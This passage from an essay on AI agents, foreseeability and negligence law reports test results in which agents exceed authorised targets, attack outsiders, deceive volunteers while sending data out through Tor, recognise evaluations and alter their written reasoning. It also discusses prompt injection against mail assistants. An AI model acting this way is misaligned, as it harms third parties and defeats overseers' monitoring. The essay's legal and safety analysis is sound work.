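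| AISI, simulation, September 2026 | Completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| AISI, cheating in hacking tests, July 2026 | Attempted out-of-scope or forbidden action | 12.6% | no figure |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |

Each test counted a different act in a different setting, so the results don't contradict one another. Astra may well respect limits more often than Sol in everyday work and still attack outsiders more often in a hard hacking exercise. But anyone who had seen only OpenAI's figures would have expected Astra to do better than Sol in AISI's simulation, where it did much worse.

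### Repeating a success

An agent's results can also vary when nothing in the test changes. In one AISI exercise, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GPT-5.5 completed every step in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. If its true success rate is 20 per cent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 89 per cent, and the chance of ten successes is about one in ten million.

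Whether to measure if an agent ever succeeds or how often it succeeds depends on the purpose of the test. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so someone assessing the danger should check whether the agent ever succeeds. A company that relies on an agent to pay invoices needs it to succeed nearly every time. If an agent has a 20 per cent success rate, two runs give the same result only 68 per cent of the time, so a single run is a poor guide to the next.

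The newest models were far more consistent in the hacking test from December, for which AISI built a small company network with strong defences and no planted way in. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Even so, 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22 per cent. The successful runs also varied widely in length. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, while the median took about 15 hours.

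These results also depended on the set-up. A configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, and the test had no human defenders. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI, which built the test, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The forecast was wrong. AISI had tested many earlier models, but their results were a poor guide to how later ones would perform.

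### Why a rate may change after release

An agent's measured failure rate depends on the situations it has met as well as on the agent itself. Suppose a payment agent makes a mistake on one ordinary message in 10,000 but obeys one in five messages from a skilled thief. If one message in 10,000 comes from a thief, the overall failure rate is 0.012 per cent. If thieves then hear about the agent and send one message in 100, the rate rises to about 0.21 per cent, more than 17 times as high, although nobody has changed the agent. Insurers rarely have this problem with house fires, because most start by accident, not because someone has learned that a house is vulnerable.

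Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that users may put a model to new uses, but their forecasts cover neither change. AISI also found that raising the cap on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured capability, so an agent that reaches the cap in a test may go further when a customer lets it continue.

The model may also recognise that it is being tested, which AISI considers the main limitation of its simulation with Astra. In April 2026 AISI reported on an OpenClaw agent that it had put in a closed environment on its own research platform. Despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the timeline of its research. The problem may be growing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being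 evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did.

It's unclear which way this distorts the results. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would with real customers, or worse because it concludes that nobody can get hurt, as Anthropic's newer models seem to have done in the simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident.

Testers look for such suspicions in the model's written reasoning, which is becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI found that Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol, in passages of roughly 1,000 tokens. Financial Express reports that some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

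Copies of one model can also fail together. Insurers usually exclude war because it destroys many houses at once, and an agent's deployer may also face many losses at once. Suppose that on one day in 1,000, a change to a popular website makes every copy of an agent fail, and that nothing else ever goes wrong. At a million runs a day, the average is 1,000 failures a day, but they all happen on the few days when the website changes. A developer who tests 3,000 runs on one day has a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing no failures. If failures were independent and happened at the same average rate, that chance would be only 5 per cent.

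For this kind of failure, the 3,000 runs count as one trial. To reach the confidence that the rule of three seems to offer, the developer would need to test on 3,000 different days without a failure, which would take about eight years.

Adding a tool to an agent creates a new system, and earlier test results only partly apply to it. Suppose a mail assistant tries to forward a password in one run out of 100 but has no tool for sending mail. Every attempt fails, so testers who count only actual harm can record none in 3,000 runs. Once a user connects a tool that sends mail, the rate of harm rises to one in 100. Testers who counted attempts would have predicted this, so what they count matters as much as the number of runs.

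Replacing the model while keeping the tools has a similar effect. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk in tests of earlier models, and concedes that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

### Counting after release

Testing predicts harm well when somebody has already thought to measure that kind of harm and the set-up is close to the one tested. AISI looked for fake identities in September because an agent had invented some in July. Help Net Security reports that the institute values information from past incidents for this reason, but considers how to find failures that no earlier model has shown an open technical question.

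General monitoring can catch some harms that nobody listed in advance. In July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The team was not looking for agents that deceive volunteers, but it found one and stopped every run within about an hour of finding it.

A deployer can also keep testing after release by expanding in stages. If it starts with 1,000 runs a day, three days without a failure put the plausible failure rate below about 0.1 per cent, or one a day. After 30 days without a failure, the limit falls to 0.01 per cent, and the deployer can grow to 10,000 runs a day while plausible failures stay at or below one a day. The test situations come from real customers, so the deployer doesn't have to guess them, though they may change later. Jones and colleagues suggest also tracking the highest elicitation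 probability among real requests, which could warn a developer before the first failure. A deployer that has measured a failure rate can no longer claim that the harm was unforeseen, which matters for negligence.

Some failures would hit every copy at once. For these, 30 days without a failure count as only 30 trials, so they could still happen as often as one day in ten. The deployer can prepare for such a day without knowing how likely it is by capping the total that all its agents can pay out in 24 hours.

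## What the law requires a defendant to foresee

Negligence law lets people claim compensation for harm caused by someone else's carelessness. Under the test of foreseeability, a claimant must show that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated harm of the relevant kind, whether or not the defendant did. When a company's AI agent does something nobody expected, the outcome of a claim may therefore depend on how the court defines the relevant kind of harm.

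### Duty, breach and proximate cause

Cecil Abungu, a legal researcher at the University of Cambridge, reviews the American case law in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026). In state courts, a claimant must prove that she suffered an injury, that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach in fact caused the injury, and that it was also a "proximate" cause, meaning close enough to the injury for liability to be fair. Foreseeability affects duty, breach and proximate cause.

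Duty is a question for the judge. In the New York case Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad (1928), a railway guard accidentally dislodged a passenger's package of fireworks, which fell and exploded. The accident injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. Judge Cardozo, for the majority, held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen danger to a person in her position. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to everyone else, and that a jury should consider foreseeability when it decides proximate cause.

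Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the duty question, but most states have kept it. Jonathan Cardi surveyed all the American jurisdictions in 2011 and found that most courts examined the particular claimant's injury or risk, while only a handful consistently asked whether the defendant's conduct created some general range of risk. The difference matters because a judge who finds no duty can dismiss the claim before a jury hears it.

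Breach is usually a question for the jury, which considers how likely harm was, how severe it might be and what precautions were available. Judge Learned Hand put this into a formula in 1947. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss, a person who omits the precaution is careless when

B < P × L.

Juries rarely calculate anything, but the formula shows that breach depends on the risk, not the outcome. In an example Abungu takes from Cardi, two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally careless because they exposed other people to the same dangers. Courts also try to judge a defendant by what he knew or should have known at the time.

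The last check is proximate cause, where the jury decides whether the injury was of the same general nature as the risk the defendant should have foreseen. A claimant may lose at this stage if the type of injury, the sequence of events or the person injured was too unexpected.

### Burning oil and a paraffin lamp

In 1951 the crew of a ship called the *Wagon Mound* carelessly let furnace oil escape into Sydney harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding. About two days later, molten metal set fire to cotton waste floating in the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. But the oil had also fouled the wharf's slipways, which anyone could have foreseen, and an older English rule made a careless person liable for all the direct consequences of his act. In 1961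 the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for Australian cases, rejected that rule. It held that people are liable only for damage of a kind they should have foreseen, so the foreseeable fouling did not make the operators liable for the fire.

The owners of two ships that burned in the same fire also sued, and they won in 1966. Their evidence supported a finding that a competent ship's engineer would have seen a small risk of fire. The Privy Council held that even a small risk was reason enough to act, because the crew had no good reason to discharge the oil and could have stopped at no cost. The two suits ended in opposite judgments because the evidence about what the operators could have known differed.

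*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) concerned an injury that happened in an unexpected way. Post Office workers in Edinburgh went for a tea break and left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin warning lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, went to explore. A lamp fell into the hole, paraffin vapour exploded, and the younger boy fell in and was severely burned. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because nobody could have foreseen an explosion. The House of Lords allowed it because the workers should have foreseen that a lamp might burn a child, and it did not matter that nobody would have predicted how the burns happened.

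The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes summaries of American law called Restatements, which courts often follow. Under the Third Restatement of Torts, a careless person is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made his conduct careless. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it on her toe and breaks it. Handing her the gun was careless because it might go off, but its weight broke her toe, so the hunter is not liable. He would have been liable for a gunshot injury, even if the gun had gone off in some bizarre way. The Third Restatement also leaves foreseeability out of the question of whether a defendant owed a duty of care, as Arizona and Wisconsin do.

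American courts have found harm foreseeable even when it resulted from a very odd sequence of events. Abungu cites a case in which a railway collision sent an engine around a circular track until it struck a passenger in a second crash. In another, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while workers were removing the taxi. A deployer therefore gains little by showing that its agent caused an ordinary harm through steps that no tester had imagined.

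### How the description decides the case

Courts have not settled how broadly to define a "kind" of harm. In the English case *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a worker let an asbestos cement cover slip into a bath of extremely hot liquid. A minute or two later the cover broke down chemically, and liquid erupted and burned a man nearby. His employers could have foreseen a splash, but the court held that an eruption was a different kind of accident, so he lost. If the judges had described the harm as burns from hot liquid, he would have had a good case under *Hughes*.

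Two courts can disagree about whether the same accident was foreseeable because they describe the danger differently. In *Jolley v Sutton*, a London council left a rotten boat on its land for about two years. Two teenagers propped it up with a car jack to repair it, and it fell on one of them and paralysed him. The Court of Appeal ruled against him because it thought the foreseeable danger was that children would fall through the rotten planks. In 2000 the House of Lords ruled in his favour, describing the danger as children meddling with the boat and getting hurt.

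The same exercise works for the payment program with five rules. A thief who has a supplier's secret key sends a signed request to change the supplier's bank details, and the program pays the thief.

| Description of the harm | Would a careful author have foreseen it? | Precaution it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A payment goes wrong | Certainly | None in particular |
| Someone who controls a supplier's account redirects a payment | Yes, by comparing rules 3 and 4 | Telephone the supplier before changing the details |
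| A thief copies the key from the supplier's old laptop and redirects a payment | Perhaps not | Telephone the supplier |
| This thief redirects £18,400 on 3 March | No | Telephone the supplier |

The company's lawyer will argue for one of the last two descriptions, and the claimant's lawyer for one of the first two. But the same telephone call would have prevented the harm described in each of the last three, which is a reason not to decide the case on the narrower descriptions.

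Hand's formula makes the reason more precise. Suppose the company receives 200 requests a year to change bank details, and checking each one by phone costs £10, or £2,000 in total. If one request in 500 comes from a thief and the average theft costs £30,000, the expected loss is 200 × 1/500 × £30,000 = £12,000 a year. The calls cost less than that, so a company that doesn't make them is careless. Now suppose the company's lawyer asks only about a theft involving this supplier on this day. With 400 suppliers and 250 working days, there are 100,000 such combinations, and the expected loss from each is 12 pence. The calls protect against all 100,000 at once, so their expected losses have to be added together, even though 12 pence alone looks too small to justify any precaution. Carelessness therefore depends on the whole group of events that a precaution would prevent, even if nobody could have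 predicted the particular event that happened.

This also limits how broad the description can be. If a power cut made the program pay an invoice twice, telephoning suppliers would not have prevented it. The company's failure to call them should therefore not make it liable for the second payment, just as the hunter is not liable for the broken toe.

For agents, the right description of the foreseeable harm may be quite broad, because some precautions work against many different causes. A daily cap on payments limits the damage from a thief, a misread invoice or a fault that nobody has thought of. "The agent pays out money that it shouldn't" is therefore specific enough to suggest a precaution, even though this could happen in thousands of ways. A deployer without a cap could not defend itself by arguing that the particular cause was new.

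Courts in many countries restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, so a supplier who lost money as in the payment example would more likely rely on its contract. But the same reasoning about foreseeability applies to a physical injury such as a burn.

### Harm through someone else's crime

In the payment case the thief chose to steal, and a defendant can argue that another person's deliberate act breaks the chain between his own carelessness and the harm. Lawyers call such an act an intervening cause. English judges considered one in 1773, in *Scott v Shepherd*. Shepherd threw a lit firework into a crowded market, two other people each threw it on to protect themselves, and it put out Scott's eye. The court held Shepherd liable. Justice Blackstone dissented, but Abungu sees an early form of reasoning from foreseeability in his opinion, because Blackstone suggested that an intervening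 act need not break the chain if the injury was a predictable result of the original wrong.

Those two people were only protecting themselves. Courts have been slower to hold a defendant liable for someone else's crime. In a 1910 Kentucky case, a railway spilled petrol in a street and a man struck a match. The court held that the railway could be liable if he was lighting a cigar, but not if he meant to start a fire.

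Modern courts ask instead whether the crime was one of the dangers that made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole jewellery, and the decorator had to pay for it because the risk of theft is the reason to lock a door. Similarly, under the Third Restatement, conduct can be careless because it gives another person an opening to do wrong.

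On that approach, the thief's crime doesn't excuse the company that ran the payment program, because the only reason to telephone suppliers is to catch thieves. Prompt injection usually won't excuse a deployer either. A deployer who gives an assistant access to private mail, strangers' messages and a way to send data out has created the combination that Willison warned about, and the risk of such an attack is what makes the arrangement careless.

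The defence can still succeed in two situations. The first is when the crime falls outside the risk the company failed to guard against. If a company neglects to protect its agent against fraudulent mail and a burglar then steals the server, the burglary is unrelated to that neglect. The second is when no reasonable precaution would have stopped the crime. If the thief also controlled the supplier's telephone, calling the supplier would not have prevented the loss, so the company's failure to call did not cause it.

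Some lawyers would extend the defence to the agent itself. Abungu reports that Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland argue that the unforeseeable actions of an AI system often break the link between a human error and the harm. This treats the agent rather like the man with the match. But unlike the man, the agent can't be sued or prosecuted, so the victim would have nobody to claim from.

### Abungu's case for relaxing the duty test

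Abungu objects to the way many legal scholars reason about unpredictable machines. Yavar Bathaee, for example, asks how a reasonable person could foresee what an AI system will do if its own makers cannot. Abungu replies that the makers chose to build it that way. He draws on work by Andrew Selbst, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Elizabeth Kumar about abstraction, the engineer's practice of defining a component only by its inputs and outputs. For a coffee machine, the engineer specifies water, beans and coffee, but not where the water and beans come from. Every such boundary excludes some problems, and the engineer decides where to draw it.

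In his view, developers make two decisions of this kind when they build an agent. They choose large neural networks over decision trees or lists of rules because the networks perform better, even though they are harder to explain. They also specify a goal but give up control over the steps the system takes to reach it. A developer who profits from these decisions should not be able to use the resulting unpredictability to avoid liability.

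Abungu's proposed reform is narrower than his argument, covering only personal injuries caused by highly autonomous agents, in claims against their developers under American law. He would leave breach and proximate cause unchanged, because juries deciding those questions already consider general risks as well as particular facts. He would change how courts decide duty, especially in states such as New York, where a judge may examine foreseeability in great detail and end the case early. He wants those courts to hold that any personal injury resulting from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of a developer's agent is foreseeable. In states that start by presuming a duty, he would have judges set the presumption aside only in extraordinary circumstances, such as when national security is at stake.

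Two other scholars reach similar conclusions with less change to the law. Gabriel Weil would have courts ask, at the stage of proximate cause, whether the developer should have anticipated the general risk, even if nobody could have anticipated the specific harm. Maarten Herbosch thinks the existing rules need only small adjustments, because a claim can succeed if a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm. Both positions are close to *Hughes*. Abungu thinks they show why unpredictability should not defeat a claim, but not why the law should favour the victim. His reason for favouring the victim is the choices developers make.

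Calling these matters of choice has a weakness. He acknowledges that transparent systems are usually less accurate or harder to scale up, and for many of the tasks people give agents, nobody can build a transparent system that does the job at all. The choice is then between releasing an unpredictable agent and releasing none, so the argument becomes one about taking a known risk for profit. That is still a good reason for liability, but it is the traditional argument for strict liability, where the claimant need not prove carelessness.

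### When the surroundings are the cause

The payment program is a harder case for the argument. Its author wrote down every step, so it is as transparent as a system can be, yet it still paid a thief. Nobody gave up explainability for accuracy, so a developer's choice of architecture cannot be the reason to hold anyone liable. If courts relaxed the duty test only for harms caused by opacity, the relaxed test would often not apply to agents, because much of what they do depends on messages, tools and other agents.

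Abungu discusses a case of this sort without separating it from the others. In his example, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. He imagines the developer arguing that the error came from an interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and that no reasonable developer could have anticipated it. He thinks this argument could end the case under present law in a state like New York. It would not under his proposal, because the patient suffered a personal injury from a malfunction. He rejects limiting the duty to harms that a claimant can trace to a particular design choice.

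So the proposed rule covers harms from the environment, but the stated reason for it fits them less well. The part of the reason about autonomy can be adapted to these harms, because someone decided to connect the agent to the hospital's records and let it act on them without a doctor's approval. That decision was as deliberate as the choice of a neural network, and someone would have had to make it even for a system that did not learn and was not opaque. But that person may not be the developer. The hospital may have chosen the data, the permissions and the level of supervision, and the owner of an OpenClaw agent chooses nearly all of them. The adapted reason therefore often applies to a deployer or user, while the proposal makes the developer the defendant.

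Weil's and Herbosch's arguments apply here unchanged, because they don't depend on why the harm was hard to predict. A wrongly ordered list of patients is an obvious danger in any scheduling system, whether the fault lies in the network or in the hospital's records. But their approach would not help a claimant whose judge dismissed the case at the duty stage, where the categorical rule has an advantage.

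It is also fair to describe the harm more broadly when deciding duty than when deciding breach. "Personal injury from misuse, misalignment or malfunction" doesn't identify any precaution, so it can't help decide whether a developer was careless. But a finding of duty means only that the developer had to take some care, and few people would deny that the developer of an agent that schedules surgery should take some.

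### Trades at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal's judgment in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerns an accident between programs that contained no machine learning. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and one of its own programs placed about 98 per cent of the orders that kept the market supplied. B2C2, a trading company, used a program that set its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who wrote the program, realised that it would stop if it found too few orders, so he gave it a fallback price for selling ether, one of the currencies. He first set this price very high, then reduced it to 50 bitcoins for one ether and finally to 10.

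On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to its own program, which could no longer read prices from other exchanges and stopped placing orders. Trades gradually used up the existing orders. By 19 April so few were left that Quoine's system wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as possibly unable to repay. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which by then was Boonen's fallback. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoins. At the market rate of roughly 0.04 bitcoin per ether, it would have received about 12.

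Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 knew or should have known it. The case concerned contract law rather than negligence, but the judges faced a similar difficulty because they had to decide what a person knew about trades made between two machines overnight.

The programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. Four of the five judges therefore examined what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept his price, and whether he had set out to take advantage of that. "Programmers are not expected to be prophets", the majority wrote, and it was enough for him to know of the type of mistake without predicting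 the details.

They found that he had not. He had known that the fallback might be used and that someone's error was one possible cause, but he had mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. To know of the customers' mistake, he would have had to foresee a "perfect storm" that began with a fault in Quoine's program. The Singapore Court of Appeal also doubted that the customers' mistake was of the right kind, since it concerned how the exchange would behave and not the terms of the trade. B2C2 won on breach of contract, but the court rejected its claim that Quoine had held the bitcoins in trust.

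The majority described the mistake broadly, as in *Hughes*, but required a great deal of knowledge about it. Someone who knows that an error is one possible cause of a trade doesn't know that it is the only one. In negligence, foreseeing a real possibility can be enough, as the second *Wagon Mound* case shows. A negligence claim would also have focused more on Quoine's conduct. A company that places nearly all the orders on an exchange can foresee what will happen to prices if it stops, and a cap on the price of forced purchases would have limited the damage.

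Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought the majority's question artificial. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew all the circumstances would have thought of the trades. Boonen's own reaction, at 6.15 the next morning, was to email Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords" and would have let Quoine undo the trades. His test does not require foresight, which makes it attractive for agents that surprise everybody. But it works only where the harm can be reversed and nobody else has relied on the trade, so it could not help the heart patient's family.

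It's unclear how the majority's approach would apply to an agent built on a language model. The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that might be said to have "a mind of its own". The majority stressed that the programs were deterministic, but determinism seems to be the wrong dividing line. A model that always takes its most probable continuation is deterministic, yet nobody chose the price it will offer. Boonen's thoughts were informative because he had typed the number 10. An agent may have a developer who trained the model, a deployer who wrote its instructions and a user who gave it a task, and it's possible that none of them thought about prices. The judgment's treatment of later knowledge is more useful for such cases. A deployer who notices that its agent is profiting from other people's errors, and leaves it running for that reason, can't rely on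 having been innocent when the agent was set up.

### What legislators have added

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems but does not itself award compensation. Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk will have to assess and reduce the dangers of such misuse, so testing a high-risk agent only in isolation would not be enough.

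The new Product Liability Directive governs compensation for harm from products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and a claimant has to prove a defect but not carelessness. Article 7 lists what a court must consider when it decides whether a product is defective, including the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including through interconnection, and any ability the product has to keep learning after release. The maker of a mail assistant designed to accept other companies' tools will therefore find it hard to argue that problems caused by those tools were unforeseeable. The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, so it would not help a supplier whose payment went to a thief.

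In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin have proposed a similar step. Their AI LEAD Act, announced by Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims Against AI Companies*, would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims over them.

Since 1 January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system autonomously caused the harm (Counsel Stack, *California § 1714.46*, 2025). The rule comes from AB 316, which became law on 13 October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025). The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this argument, but its analysis of *AB 316* (2025) described one who had tried. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his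 flight, and the airline told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

The new law does not change the rules on foreseeability, and a claimant still has to prove every part of her case. TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had worried that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system, including evidence on whether a harm was foreseeable. Senators amended the bill on 2 September to clarify which defences and evidence were still allowed, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' report on *AB 316* (2025). The final text, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

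In California, then, the developer of the hospital's scheduling agent may not defend itself by saying "the agent did this by itself". It may still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected an agent to move a heart patient down the list, and the court would have to decide how to describe the harm. It is less clear whether the developer may argue that the agent's decision was independent enough to be an intervening cause, because the law permits arguments about causation but this one is very close to the forbidden defense.

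## Who can foresee the harm

The developer of the hospital's scheduling agent never saw the hospital's records, and the hospital never saw the model's test results. Most agents depend on several organisations, each of which holds some of the facts needed to foresee a harm. When a defendant claims that it could not have foreseen a harm, a court therefore has to ask which facts it had and which it could have obtained.

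### What six parties know

Three other parties matter besides the developer, deployer and user. A tool provider writes the software the agent acts through. A host runs the computers the agent reaches, as Hugging Face did in July. A regulator makes and enforces the rules.

| Party | What it knows | What it can change | Kinds of harm it can anticipate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, test results, transcripts of its own runs, customers' reports | The model, its safeguards, whether to release it | Tendencies that appear in many settings, such as obeying strangers' text |
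| Tool provider | What the tool does, how it fails, who can write to the data it returns | Defaults, checks and error messages | Leaks and mistakes through that tool |
| Deployer | The job, the customers, the combination of tools | Instructions, permissions, spending caps, human approval | Harms typical of the job, such as a wrong payment |
| User | The task, and private facts such as an allergy | The request, tools added later, when to stop | Harm to their own affairs, and harm the task invites |
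| Host | Its own weaknesses, its traffic, the value of its data | Repairs, access controls, monitoring | Break-ins by any intruder, human or machine |
| Regulator | Incidents at many companies, if they must report them | Rules on testing, release and reporting | Harms that have already happened somewhere |

One organisation can fill several rows. In its July tests, OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, so it could not claim that another company had withheld the facts. A row can also be empty. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, describes employees who start using an agent without the IT or legal department knowing it exists. In that case, nobody with authority has chosen the agent's permissions.

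A developer is more likely than any one customer to learn of a rare fault, because it can collect reports from all its customers. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 runs, and 1,000 customers each make 1,000 runs a year. Each customer has about a 1 per cent chance of meeting the fault that year, while the developer would hear of it about ten times if customers reported it. A regulator could collect reports across several developers in the same way.

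### Three facts in three companies

An invented case shows how a harm can escape everybody. An online clinic lets an agent approve a standard antibiotic at night. The agent looks up the patient's record with another company's tool and, if the record lists no allergy, sends the prescription to a pharmacy. The clinic tested the agent on 3,000 daytime requests without a mistake. Three companies each know one relevant fact:

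- The developer knows that when a tool returns an empty list, its model concludes that there is nothing to list.
- The tool provider knows that its tool returns an empty list between two and three each morning, while the record server is down for maintenance.
- The clinic knows that its agent approves antibiotics at that hour without a doctor.

Together, these facts show that the agent will ignore every allergy between two and three in the morning. If ten people ask for the antibiotic during that hour each night and one patient in 50 is allergic to it, the agent will endanger somebody about once every five nights. People can work this out without understanding the neural network, and studying the network would not reveal the server's maintenance hours.

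The developer has never heard of the clinic, and the tool provider assumes nobody relies on the tool at night. The clinic considered allergies but believed its check dealt with them. One line of code that made the tool return an error would have prevented the harm.

There are reasons not to excuse all three companies. The clinic could have asked what the tool returns when the server is down, or found out by disconnecting the server during a test. It deals with both of the other companies, so it was in the best position to collect the facts. The tool provider could have documented the fault. But nobody can ask about every fault they have no reason to suspect, and customers would not read a list of a thousand oddities.

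### Blame for the decision to delegate

If all three companies took reasonable care, Matthias's argument would imply a responsibility gap, even though nothing in the clinic's system learned anything after release. In their literature review, Tibebu and Shemtaga call people who think nobody can close such gaps fatalists, and contrast them with deflationists such as Königs, who doubts that the gap is a real problem. They also cite Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. This distinction helps here because the companies may owe the patient an account of what happened even if none of them is culpable.

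Another reply is that the blame belongs to the earlier decision to release or use the agent. The clinic didn't know about the server, but it knew that its agent would meet untested situations. Porter distinguishes deciding under risk, where people can give each outcome a probability, from deciding under uncertainty, where they cannot determine all the outcomes beforehand. In practice, decision-makers treat uncertainty as risk because they need a threshold to act on. On her account, whoever deploys the system imposes a risk of harm on other people, in a certain way and for a certain reason. Even someone who was not negligent is blameworthy if the purpose did not justify the risk.

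That condition matters, because knowingly releasing something unpredictable isn't always wrong. Car makers know that some of their cars will kill people. Porter asks, among other things, whether the people exposed to a risk also benefit from it. The clinic's patients take on a risk but get treatment at night. Website owners get nothing when a developer tests an agent on the open internet, so the developer needs a stronger reason or stricter limits.

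Porter's main argument is that a loss of control doesn't cancel responsibility. In her example, Jacinta is riding in a self-driving car when a child runs into a street striped with the shadows of trees. The sensors detect the child a few seconds late, and the car asks Jacinta to take over when she no longer has time. Porter treats the car as a proxy, something that acts in another's place, and identifies three levels of people who delegated to it. Jacinta handed over the driving, regulators approved the car, and developers set the limits of its behaviour.

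Starting something doesn't make a person responsible for everything that follows. For example, the organiser of a cricket match isn't responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder. Delegation differs because the people who delegate authorise a proxy to take their place. Porter concludes that the consequences are attributable to those people as if they had acted themselves, even the consequences they didn't foresee. This opens them to moral appraisal, but whether they are to blame depends on how they weighed the risk.

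Porter's argument is weakest on authorisation. An employer who sends an assistant to the library doesn't authorise a burglary on the way, and OpenAI did not authorise an attack on Hugging Face. Porter could reply that a human assistant takes on a share of the responsibility, while today's machines cannot because they are not moral agents. That would show only that the machine isn't responsible, and harm done outside the task might still be nobody's fault. Her account of risk answers the objection better, because a developer that has seen its agents go beyond their tasks and deploys them again has accepted the risk that they will do so again.

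### Too many people to ask

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the same harm. He means answerability, the duty to give one's reasons to the people one has harmed. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. She need not have been at fault.

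Kiener's model is Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver took every care, but it would be callous of him to treat the death as nothing to do with him. The parents may ask him to explain what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and failed. Kiener distinguishes this from strict liability, where a defendant has to pay however careful he was. The driver can escape blame by showing that he was careful, but he still has to answer to the parents.

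When AI controls a car, many people are in the driver's position. Carol writes software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a short gap in fog for clear conditions. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Kiener holds both Carol and Dan answerable for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others are also responsible. But if another fault causes a crash before someone's faulty system would have, she is not answerable, because she did not cause it.

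On this view, the clinic, the tool provider and the developer are all answerable to the patient. A host might be too, since an agency whose server runs a stranger's commands has contributed to the break-in and had a duty to guard against it.

Foresight still matters in Kiener's account. People's obligations concern types of harm, so a company can still argue that it had no duty to guard against the type that occurred, which reopens the dispute over how to describe the harm. He also sees a practical dilemma, since nobody can hold hundreds of contributors to account, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. The dilemma seems less severe for agents than he suggests. He allows that people with a larger share may have a stronger duty to answer and may be the right ones to approach first, so a victim could reasonably start with whoever knew most and could have prevented the harm most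 cheaply.

He challenges those who still see a gap to explain why anyone would need blame once a fair system of answering exists. One reason is that an explanation does not pay for treatment. Another is that blame motivates companies to take care next time, although a duty to pay would too.

### The impossibility theorem

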